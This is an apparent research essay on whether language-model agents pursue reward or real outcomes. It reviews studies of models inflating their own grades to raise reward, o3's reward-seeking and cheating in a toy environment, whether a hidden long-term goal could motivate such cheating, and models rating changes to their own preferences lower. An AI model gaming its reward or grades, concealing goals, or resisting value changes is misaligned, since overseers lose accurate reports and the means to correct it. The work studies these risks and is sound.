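The robot could control its reward by pressing a wet sponge against its probe. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) let language models choose their own reward, which is even easier. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on arithmetic, on judging whether film reviews were positive, and on summarising news articles.

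In one condition, the model answered and then gave itself a grade, which became its reward. In a second, it also graded itself, but its reward came from an outside measure of accuracy. In a third, it gave no grade, and its reward came from the same outside measure.

If a top grade always earns the maximum reward of 1, and honest work earns at most $r$ at each step, an honest step costs the model at least

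$$1 - r$$

in expected total reward. Africa and Ting prove that this holds however much or little the model's later rewards count. Reinforcement learning should therefore favour models that give themselves top grades.

This happened most clearly with the summaries. When Llama's own grades set its reward, the reward rose to nearly 1, while its accuracy was only about 0.05. With an outside measure and no self-grading, its accuracy was about 0.20. Self-grades for summaries exceeded accuracy by 0.92 when they determined the reward and by 0.55 when they didn't. So the models were overconfident even without control over the reward, and that control added about 0.37 to the gap. For film reviews, the gap was only about 0.20 even when the grades set the reward.

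Inflated grades and real learning could occur together. Mistral reached an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while still grading itself too highly.

Africa and Ting call this wireheading, which means manipulating the measurement of reward and neglecting the task. Their comparison of the conditions shows that control over the reward caused much of the inflation, but it doesn't show whether the models came to pursue reward. Every high grade brought a high reward, which directly strengthened the habit of writing high grades. A model with this habit and no interest in reward would have earned just as much reward.

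We could separate the two by teaching the trained model that low grades now earn the reward, then testing it without further training. A model that pursues reward should switch to low grades, while a model with the habit should keep writing high ones. This resembles the test in which the robot learns that its hose now dries the soil.

### Approval as an end or as a means

A model that reliably does what its grader rewards may not value the grader's approval in itself. It might want approval because a low score could lead its developers to change one of its other goals. Højmark and colleagues use a definition of reward-seeking that covers both motives, and their test doesn't distinguish them.

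This matters for the two-way division because a world-directed goal can produce the same behaviour. Suppose the gardener replaces any robot whose probe gives a low reading. W can't water the bed if she replaces it, so it may press the sponge against the probe to prevent that. In a test that changed only which reading the gardener rewarded, W would behave just like O. They would behave differently once the gardener could no longer replace them, because W would no longer need the sponge.

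In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one participant argued that o3's behaviour makes a hidden long-term goal unlikely, because a model with such a goal would be foolish to reveal its misbehaviour for a toy reward. Another replied that the model might correctly expect little to happen if caught, since developers rarely respond to this sort of cheating with extensive retraining. Such a model could also have learned that seeking reward usually works, and follow this as a rule of thumb without thinking about its long-term goal each time.

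I find the objection persuasive for a model that plans carefully, but less so for one that seeks reward out of habit. The participant who gave the reply also doubted that this model was covertly pursuing a long-term goal, because it wasn't capable enough at long tasks, but argued that nobody could tell its motive from the evidence. Questions about reward set off so much reasoning about the test's purpose that the transcripts supported almost any interpretation.

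### Different goals in different tasks

Højmark and colleagues measure reward-seeking for a model on a particular range of tasks rather than treating it as a fixed trait, because a model might reason about its grader when it writes code but rely on habits that please users when it chats. The uneven growth across o3's tasks is consistent with this, though the model may just have recalled the documents less often in some tasks.

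If they are right about context, a single model could resemble O in one setting and H in another. Shard theory predicts this kind of mixture, except that one part would be a concern with the grader. The two-way division could describe that part without describing the whole model.

A much simpler task shows a model's habits alongside its assigned goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the language model GPT-OSS-20B had to reach a goal square in a grid described in text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key 17% of the time. Of the moves that didn't lead efficiently to the goal, 75% were towards the key.

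In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model collected the key in 67.3% of its attempts. It reached the goal 71.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% in the same grid without a key.

The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on keys and chests also collected keys it couldn't use, but it had earned rewards by opening chests with keys. GPT-OSS-20B received no reward for collecting keys in this experiment. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it learned to associate keys with progress in games during its earlier training. Its tendency to go for the key resembles a contextual heuristic that operates alongside the goal in the prompt but usually doesn't override it.

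In some of its other mistakes, the model may have been pursuing the right goal with the wrong beliefs, like W when it failed to notice the cup. Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to reconstruct the model's apparent map of the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map.

But with only four possible moves, some of these matches would occur by chance. Overall, the real grid predicted the model's moves slightly better than the reconstructed map did (about 87% versus 82.5%). When the researchers edited the model's internal activity at a single layer, its moves didn't change, so they couldn't confirm that the model was using the reconstructed map.

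## Do heuristics merge into a single goal as agents become more capable?

GPT-OSS-20B usually reached its assigned goal, but it sometimes took a detour for a key it didn't need. Habits like this could be temporary. If agents merge their heuristics into one goal as they become more capable, the two-way division will describe those agents, even though it can't classify H.

### From many rules to one goal

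Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, argued in 2022 that this is what we should expect. In *Value Formation*, he pictures an agent that has learned a model of the causes and effects around it. Each heuristic looks at some part of this model and recommends actions. Training changes the agent in small steps, and each step has to improve its performance straight away. The argument then runs as follows:

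1. The world is too varied for fixed rules. A robot that knows only pale soil and hoses will meet gardens that have neither. Training therefore builds a planner, which takes a target such as "the tank is full" and searches for actions that bring it about.
2. The planner needs targets, but training can't simply aim it at reward. The agent may have no concept of reward, as Stone Age people had no concept of genes. A planner aimed straight at reward would also bypass the heuristics and lose the know-how they contain, so performance would drop.
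3. The heuristics therefore set the targets at first. They can also interfere with the search or override its result. In people, pain sets a problem to solve, fear keeps some options out of mind, and a sudden threat makes them step back before they have thought about it.
4. The planner does better if it understands the heuristics, so it studies them. It notes when each one is active, imagines other situations to see how each would respond, and infers what each tends to achieve.
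5. It combines these inferred aims into fewer and more general ones, and pursues those instead. Ruthenis calls this value compilation.

He gives several reasons for the last step. Conflicting aims waste effort, and going through a long list of them takes time. A general aim also applies in situations where the old triggers never occur. Training might even instil a drive to combine the aims, because the heuristics together are a better guide to what earns reward than any one of them alone.

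After combining its aims, the agent stops caring about the originals. Ruthenis imagines a vain man who grew up loving expensive cars and silk pillows and decides that what he really values is status. He would happily exchange both for yachts and champagne. Similarly, a robot with one rule for pale soil and another for low probe readings might decide that it values wet soil. It would then water a dry bed even if someone had dyed the soil dark and the probe was gone.

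The goal an agent ends up with can depend on the order of its experiences. Suppose someone enjoys pictures of spiders and enjoys reading about them, but panics when one is near. If they live in a country with few spiders, they may conclude that they like spiders, and later treat the panic as a nuisance to suppress. If they had encountered spiders from the start, they might have reached a more mixed view. Ruthenis therefore expects the final goal to differ from whatever training rewarded.

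### Does the planner take over?

Turner liked much of this account but rejected its ending. He thought heuristics probably give rise to the planner, and he saw no reason why they should lose control of it. He viewed a utility function more as a way to measure trade-offs in a particular context, such as between ice cream and diamonds, than as a goal an agent pursues everywhere.

This exposes a gap between the third step and the fifth. The planner argument shows that a planner needs some way to score the futures it compares, but each heuristic could supply its own score whenever it is active. Ruthenis's case for a single goal requires the score to stay the same across situations, and the need for a planner doesn't establish that.

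Turner doubted the argument that heuristics must merge into a single goal because new situations fall outside all of them. Wants such as "go home" or "make people happy" already carry over to unfamiliar places, so an agent could cope with new situations by having several fairly general wants.

Another critic raised a similar doubt about an agent that has learned to win many different games. Even if the agent wants to win, it has to find out what winning involves in each new game, so the general goal gives it no initial advantage. Ruthenis answered that if the agent does well at new games, something inside it must be deriving a suitable goal from each one. The critic replied that this part of the agent might just recognise features that had led to reward in earlier games, without representing winning. It would then be a heuristic like H's, except that it would choose goals instead of actions.

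Turner also distrusted arguments that training will produce something because it would help training. Ruthenis said that he had tried to reason only from small improvements. He added that an agent whose single goal was the training reward could match any collection of heuristics, because with enough time it could work out the same heuristics. As he acknowledged, this doesn't show that training would select such an agent, even if it is true. For example, W, O and H all earn the maximum reward in the training garden, but only two of them have a goal.

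### Broader values and narrower ones

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, proposed a related account in *Value systematization* (2023). An agent systematises its values when it comes to represent them as examples of a simpler and broader value. For example, someone who values honesty for its own sake may become a utilitarian, value honesty only as a way to increase welfare, and start lying whenever lying would increase welfare more. Ngo compares this to how evolutionary theory explained many separate facts about animals.

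He describes a tension between simplicity, which favours the broader value, and conservatism, which favours keeping the values the agent already has. Neural networks show both tendencies, because training tends to find simple solutions but also changes a network gradually.

Values can also become narrower, which Ngo calls value concretisation. If an agent that values resources in general trains for a long time where money is the only resource, it may end up valuing only money. More training doesn't always produce broader goals. If the gardening robot had started out caring about wet soil everywhere, it might care about only one bed after years in one garden.

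Ngo accepts that all this is speculative. He notes that people rarely try to systematise their tastes in food. He expects AI systems to systematise less than people do, because they have more capacity and data and so less need for simplicity.

In the discussion of *Value systematization*, Ruthenis said that he had moved away from his earlier model, though he still found it plausible. He no longer saw why an agent that values three things would rewrite itself to value a fourth that summarises them. It could use the summary as a shortcut and still check its plans against the original three. For example, an agent that cares about Alice and Bob might work to improve the whole economy for their sake without coming to care about everyone else. People do lose track of the difference between a shortcut and the values it serves, which he attributed to humans continuing to learn their values throughout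 life.

Ngo replied that narrow values are often too vague to keep as they are. A person who has only moral rules has no settled way to choose between two that conflict, and may not even know exactly what counts as lying. A broader value would let them answer both questions. He thought a highly capable mind would notice and correct the parts of its thinking that didn't make sense.

Other participants suggested simpler repairs. The person could follow whichever rule feels stronger at the time, or add an exception for that kind of case. One participant compared this to chess, where experts' rules become more specific and gain more exceptions as the players improve. So Ngo gives a good reason to expect a capable agent to revise its heuristics, but it could end up with more of them.

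### What a capable agent has to know

Ruthenis takes for granted that a capable agent has a model of the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a version of this. Their agent is a policy that receives a goal $\psi$ as well as the history. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent must satisfy

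$$P(\text{success with } \pi) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\text{success with } \pi').$$

If $\delta$ is 0.1, for example, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible policy. The theorem says that we can then work out from the agent's choices how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. If the true probability is $P$, our error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

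With $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the largest possible error is about 0.24 for an agent that can handle 11 subgoals in a row and about 0.07 for one that can handle 101.

The proof gives the agent goals that force it to choose between two alternatives. For example, suppose each spray wets a patch of soil with some unknown probability. We tell the robot either to press a green button and then wet at most $k$ patches with 100 sprays, or to press a red button and then wet more than $k$. It has to aim every spray properly in both cases. A competent robot presses red when $k$ is small and green when $k$ is large. If it switches at about $k = 70$, we can infer that each spray works about 70% of the time.

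Richens and colleagues also proved that no such method works for an agent that is only good at goals its next action can achieve. They then tested a simplified version of their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. But the recovered models were still accurate on average, and improved as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

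None of this shows what an agent wants. The experimenter supplies the goal, and a competent policy must pursue whichever goal it is given, wet soil or a high reading. We need to know both the policy and the goal to recover the model, so we can't use the theorem to discover the goal. W and O could have identical models. The proof also assumes that the agent sees its environment's full state, so goals about observations and goals about the world always coincide, as in the maze with cheese in the corner.

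The theorem also doesn't show that the agent plans. Richens and colleagues point out that it proves the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one. An enormous collection of heuristics would count as containing a world model if it produced a good enough action for every goal. The theorem therefore supports the claim that general competence requires knowledge of how the world works, but it doesn't show whether that knowledge serves one goal, many goals or none.

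### Are language models' preferences becoming more consistent?

If heuristics merge, an agent's choices should become more consistent as it becomes more capable. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for this pattern in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked each model which of two it preferred, requiring it to answer "A" or "B". They asked each question several times and in both orders to estimate the probability of each choice. Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, they asked only about a sample they expected to be informative.

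They then gave each outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, and assumed that

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{s}\right), \qquad s^2 = \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2.$$

The cumulative normal distribution, $\Phi$, rises from 0 to 1. The scores that Brown and Young fitted to their maze agents work in much the same way. If the formula fits, a single ranking accounts for most of the model's choices.

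It fitted larger models better, and several other measures also improved with scale or general ability:

- **Cycles.** A model has a cycle if it prefers the first of three outcomes to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. If it chose by tossing a coin, a quarter of all triples would form cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did.
- **Gambles.** The utility of a gamble came closer to the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities.
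- **Means and ends.** In 20 small scenarios, models increasingly valued a situation according to how likely it was to lead to a good result. This pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic.
- **Free answers.** Models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest ones named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

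The scenarios about means and ends matter most here, because H values nothing as a means to something else. But the models were stating what they would prefer, and a model could have learned to state sensible preferences from human writing. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity with a linear formula, especially in larger models. As with the map that Arghal and colleagues reconstructed, finding this information doesn't show that the model uses it to choose actions.

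Consistency is also weak evidence of merging. A single heuristic with a graded response can produce a consistent ranking, as it could in the maze agents. As models got larger, their utilities also became more similar to one another, even across model families. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because the models learned from much the same text. If so, a larger model may have learned a widely shared ranking more accurately, without ever having had separate values to combine.

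The results depend on the question format. Larger models answered more consistently across variations of the same comparison, which suggests that their choices weren't just reactions to wording. But averaging over both orders of the two outcomes can hide a bias. If a model always answers "A", it appears to choose each outcome half the time, just as an indifferent model would. Requiring an answer of "A" or "B" also leaves no option for a model that values both outcomes equally or has no view.

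A larger change in the question can produce a different answer. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, but Mazeika and colleagues say that the same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked directly. They treat the pattern of choices as the model's real values. Another interpretation, based on contextual heuristics, could be that the two questions activate different habits and neither answer is more real than the other. We would need to test which answer better predicts what the model does when carrying out a task to decide between these interpretations.

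Even if the models have unified values, we can't use this method to learn whether those values concern observations or the world. In the prompt, the options "describe observations about the state of the world" and the model has to say which implied state it would prefer, so the question is already about the world. A more useful question would offer a choice between wet soil that the model will believe is dry and dry soil that it will believe is wet. A model could still answer "wet soil" out of habit, so we would then have to test how it acts. The study also covers only models from early 2025 and before, and we can't assume that its trends continued in the much stronger models that followed.

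### Which way would a merger go?

Suppose the robot has two heuristics, one that sprays pale soil and another that sprays when the reading is low, and its planner tries to infer what goal they serve. In training, both heuristics made the soil wet and raised the reading, so "wet soil" and "a high reading" summarise them equally well. This is the same tie between W and O as before, but now the robot has to choose between them.

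The balance changes if the robot has other heuristics. Suppose it could also reach the probe during training and learned to push it towards the wettest corner of the bed. All three heuristics raise the reading, but only two wet the soil, so "a high reading" is now the better summary of them. An agent that has learned many tricks for impressing its grader might therefore merge its heuristics into a goal of impressing the grader.

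Ngo gives the example of an AI system that values obedience and appearing trustworthy, and might systematise these values into "getting high reward". But he expects further systematisation to shift its goals from reward towards outcomes in the world, because it is unclear what "high reward" means once training stops and nobody is scoring the system. Similarly, in a garden without a probe, O's goal gives it nothing to do, while W can carry on as before.

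Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, suggested that a system could avoid this problem by caring about reward only in episodes that become part of its training data. Ngo replied that this condition is also unclear in many cases, such as when the system's own actions affect whether an episode is included. The goal does leave some cases unclear, but a system could still keep it if those cases rarely came up, especially if developers kept grading its work. Højmark and colleagues found that reward-seeking grew during one of o3's training runs, which is a shift toward concern with graders. That concern could have grown stronger alongside o3's other habits, so the finding doesn't show that they merged into a single goal.

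The merged goal could also be a compromise. Ruthenis expects that when an agent finds no common purpose behind two aims, it will keep both and give more weight to the one whose heuristic is stronger. The robot might then want the soil to look dark and the reading to be high, and trade one against the other.

The merger might also stop partway. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to rate futures in which one of their own preferences had reversed. Larger models rated these futures lower, particularly when the original preference was strong. These ratings are only stated attitudes, and the researchers found no sign that the models actively resisted changes to their values. But the pattern resembles Ngo's conservatism, which would slow a merger.

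Three tests could distinguish these possibilities. The first is the earlier test with the probe in a cup of water. In the second, the robot works in a new garden with no probe, where moss looks equally dark wet or dry, and the robot knows that the moss is dry. In the third, we measure how much battery power the robot will give up for one more step with the bed wet and dark and the reading high. We measure this both in the garden and at its dock, making sure that battery power is equally useful in both places.

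| What happens to the heuristics | Probe in a cup | Dry moss, no probe | Price in battery power |
|---|---|---|---|
| They keep control of the planner | waters | does nothing | can differ between places |
| They merge into "wet soil" | waters | waters | same in both places |
| They merge into "a high reading" | does nothing | does nothing | same in both places |
| They merge into a compromise | waters | does nothing | same in both places |

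The rate at which the robot trades battery power for steps shows whether it has a single goal, and its behaviour in the other two tests shows which goal. Suppose it will give up 3 units of battery power for an extra step in the garden, but will give up a step at its dock for 1 unit. If it makes both trades, it ends up with the same number of steps and 2 fewer units of battery power. Ruthenis's original argument and Ngo's account both suggest that such differences should shrink as agents become more capable. If Turner is right that utility is a contextual yardstick, they could persist even in a very capable agent.

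These predictions are harder to test because heuristics may merge late. Ngo suggests that an AI system might not systematise its values until something unfamiliar prompts it to, like a politician who thinks seriously about how to use power only after winning the election. A robot could therefore go through every test in the garden with its heuristics still separate, and merge them only when it encountered the moss.
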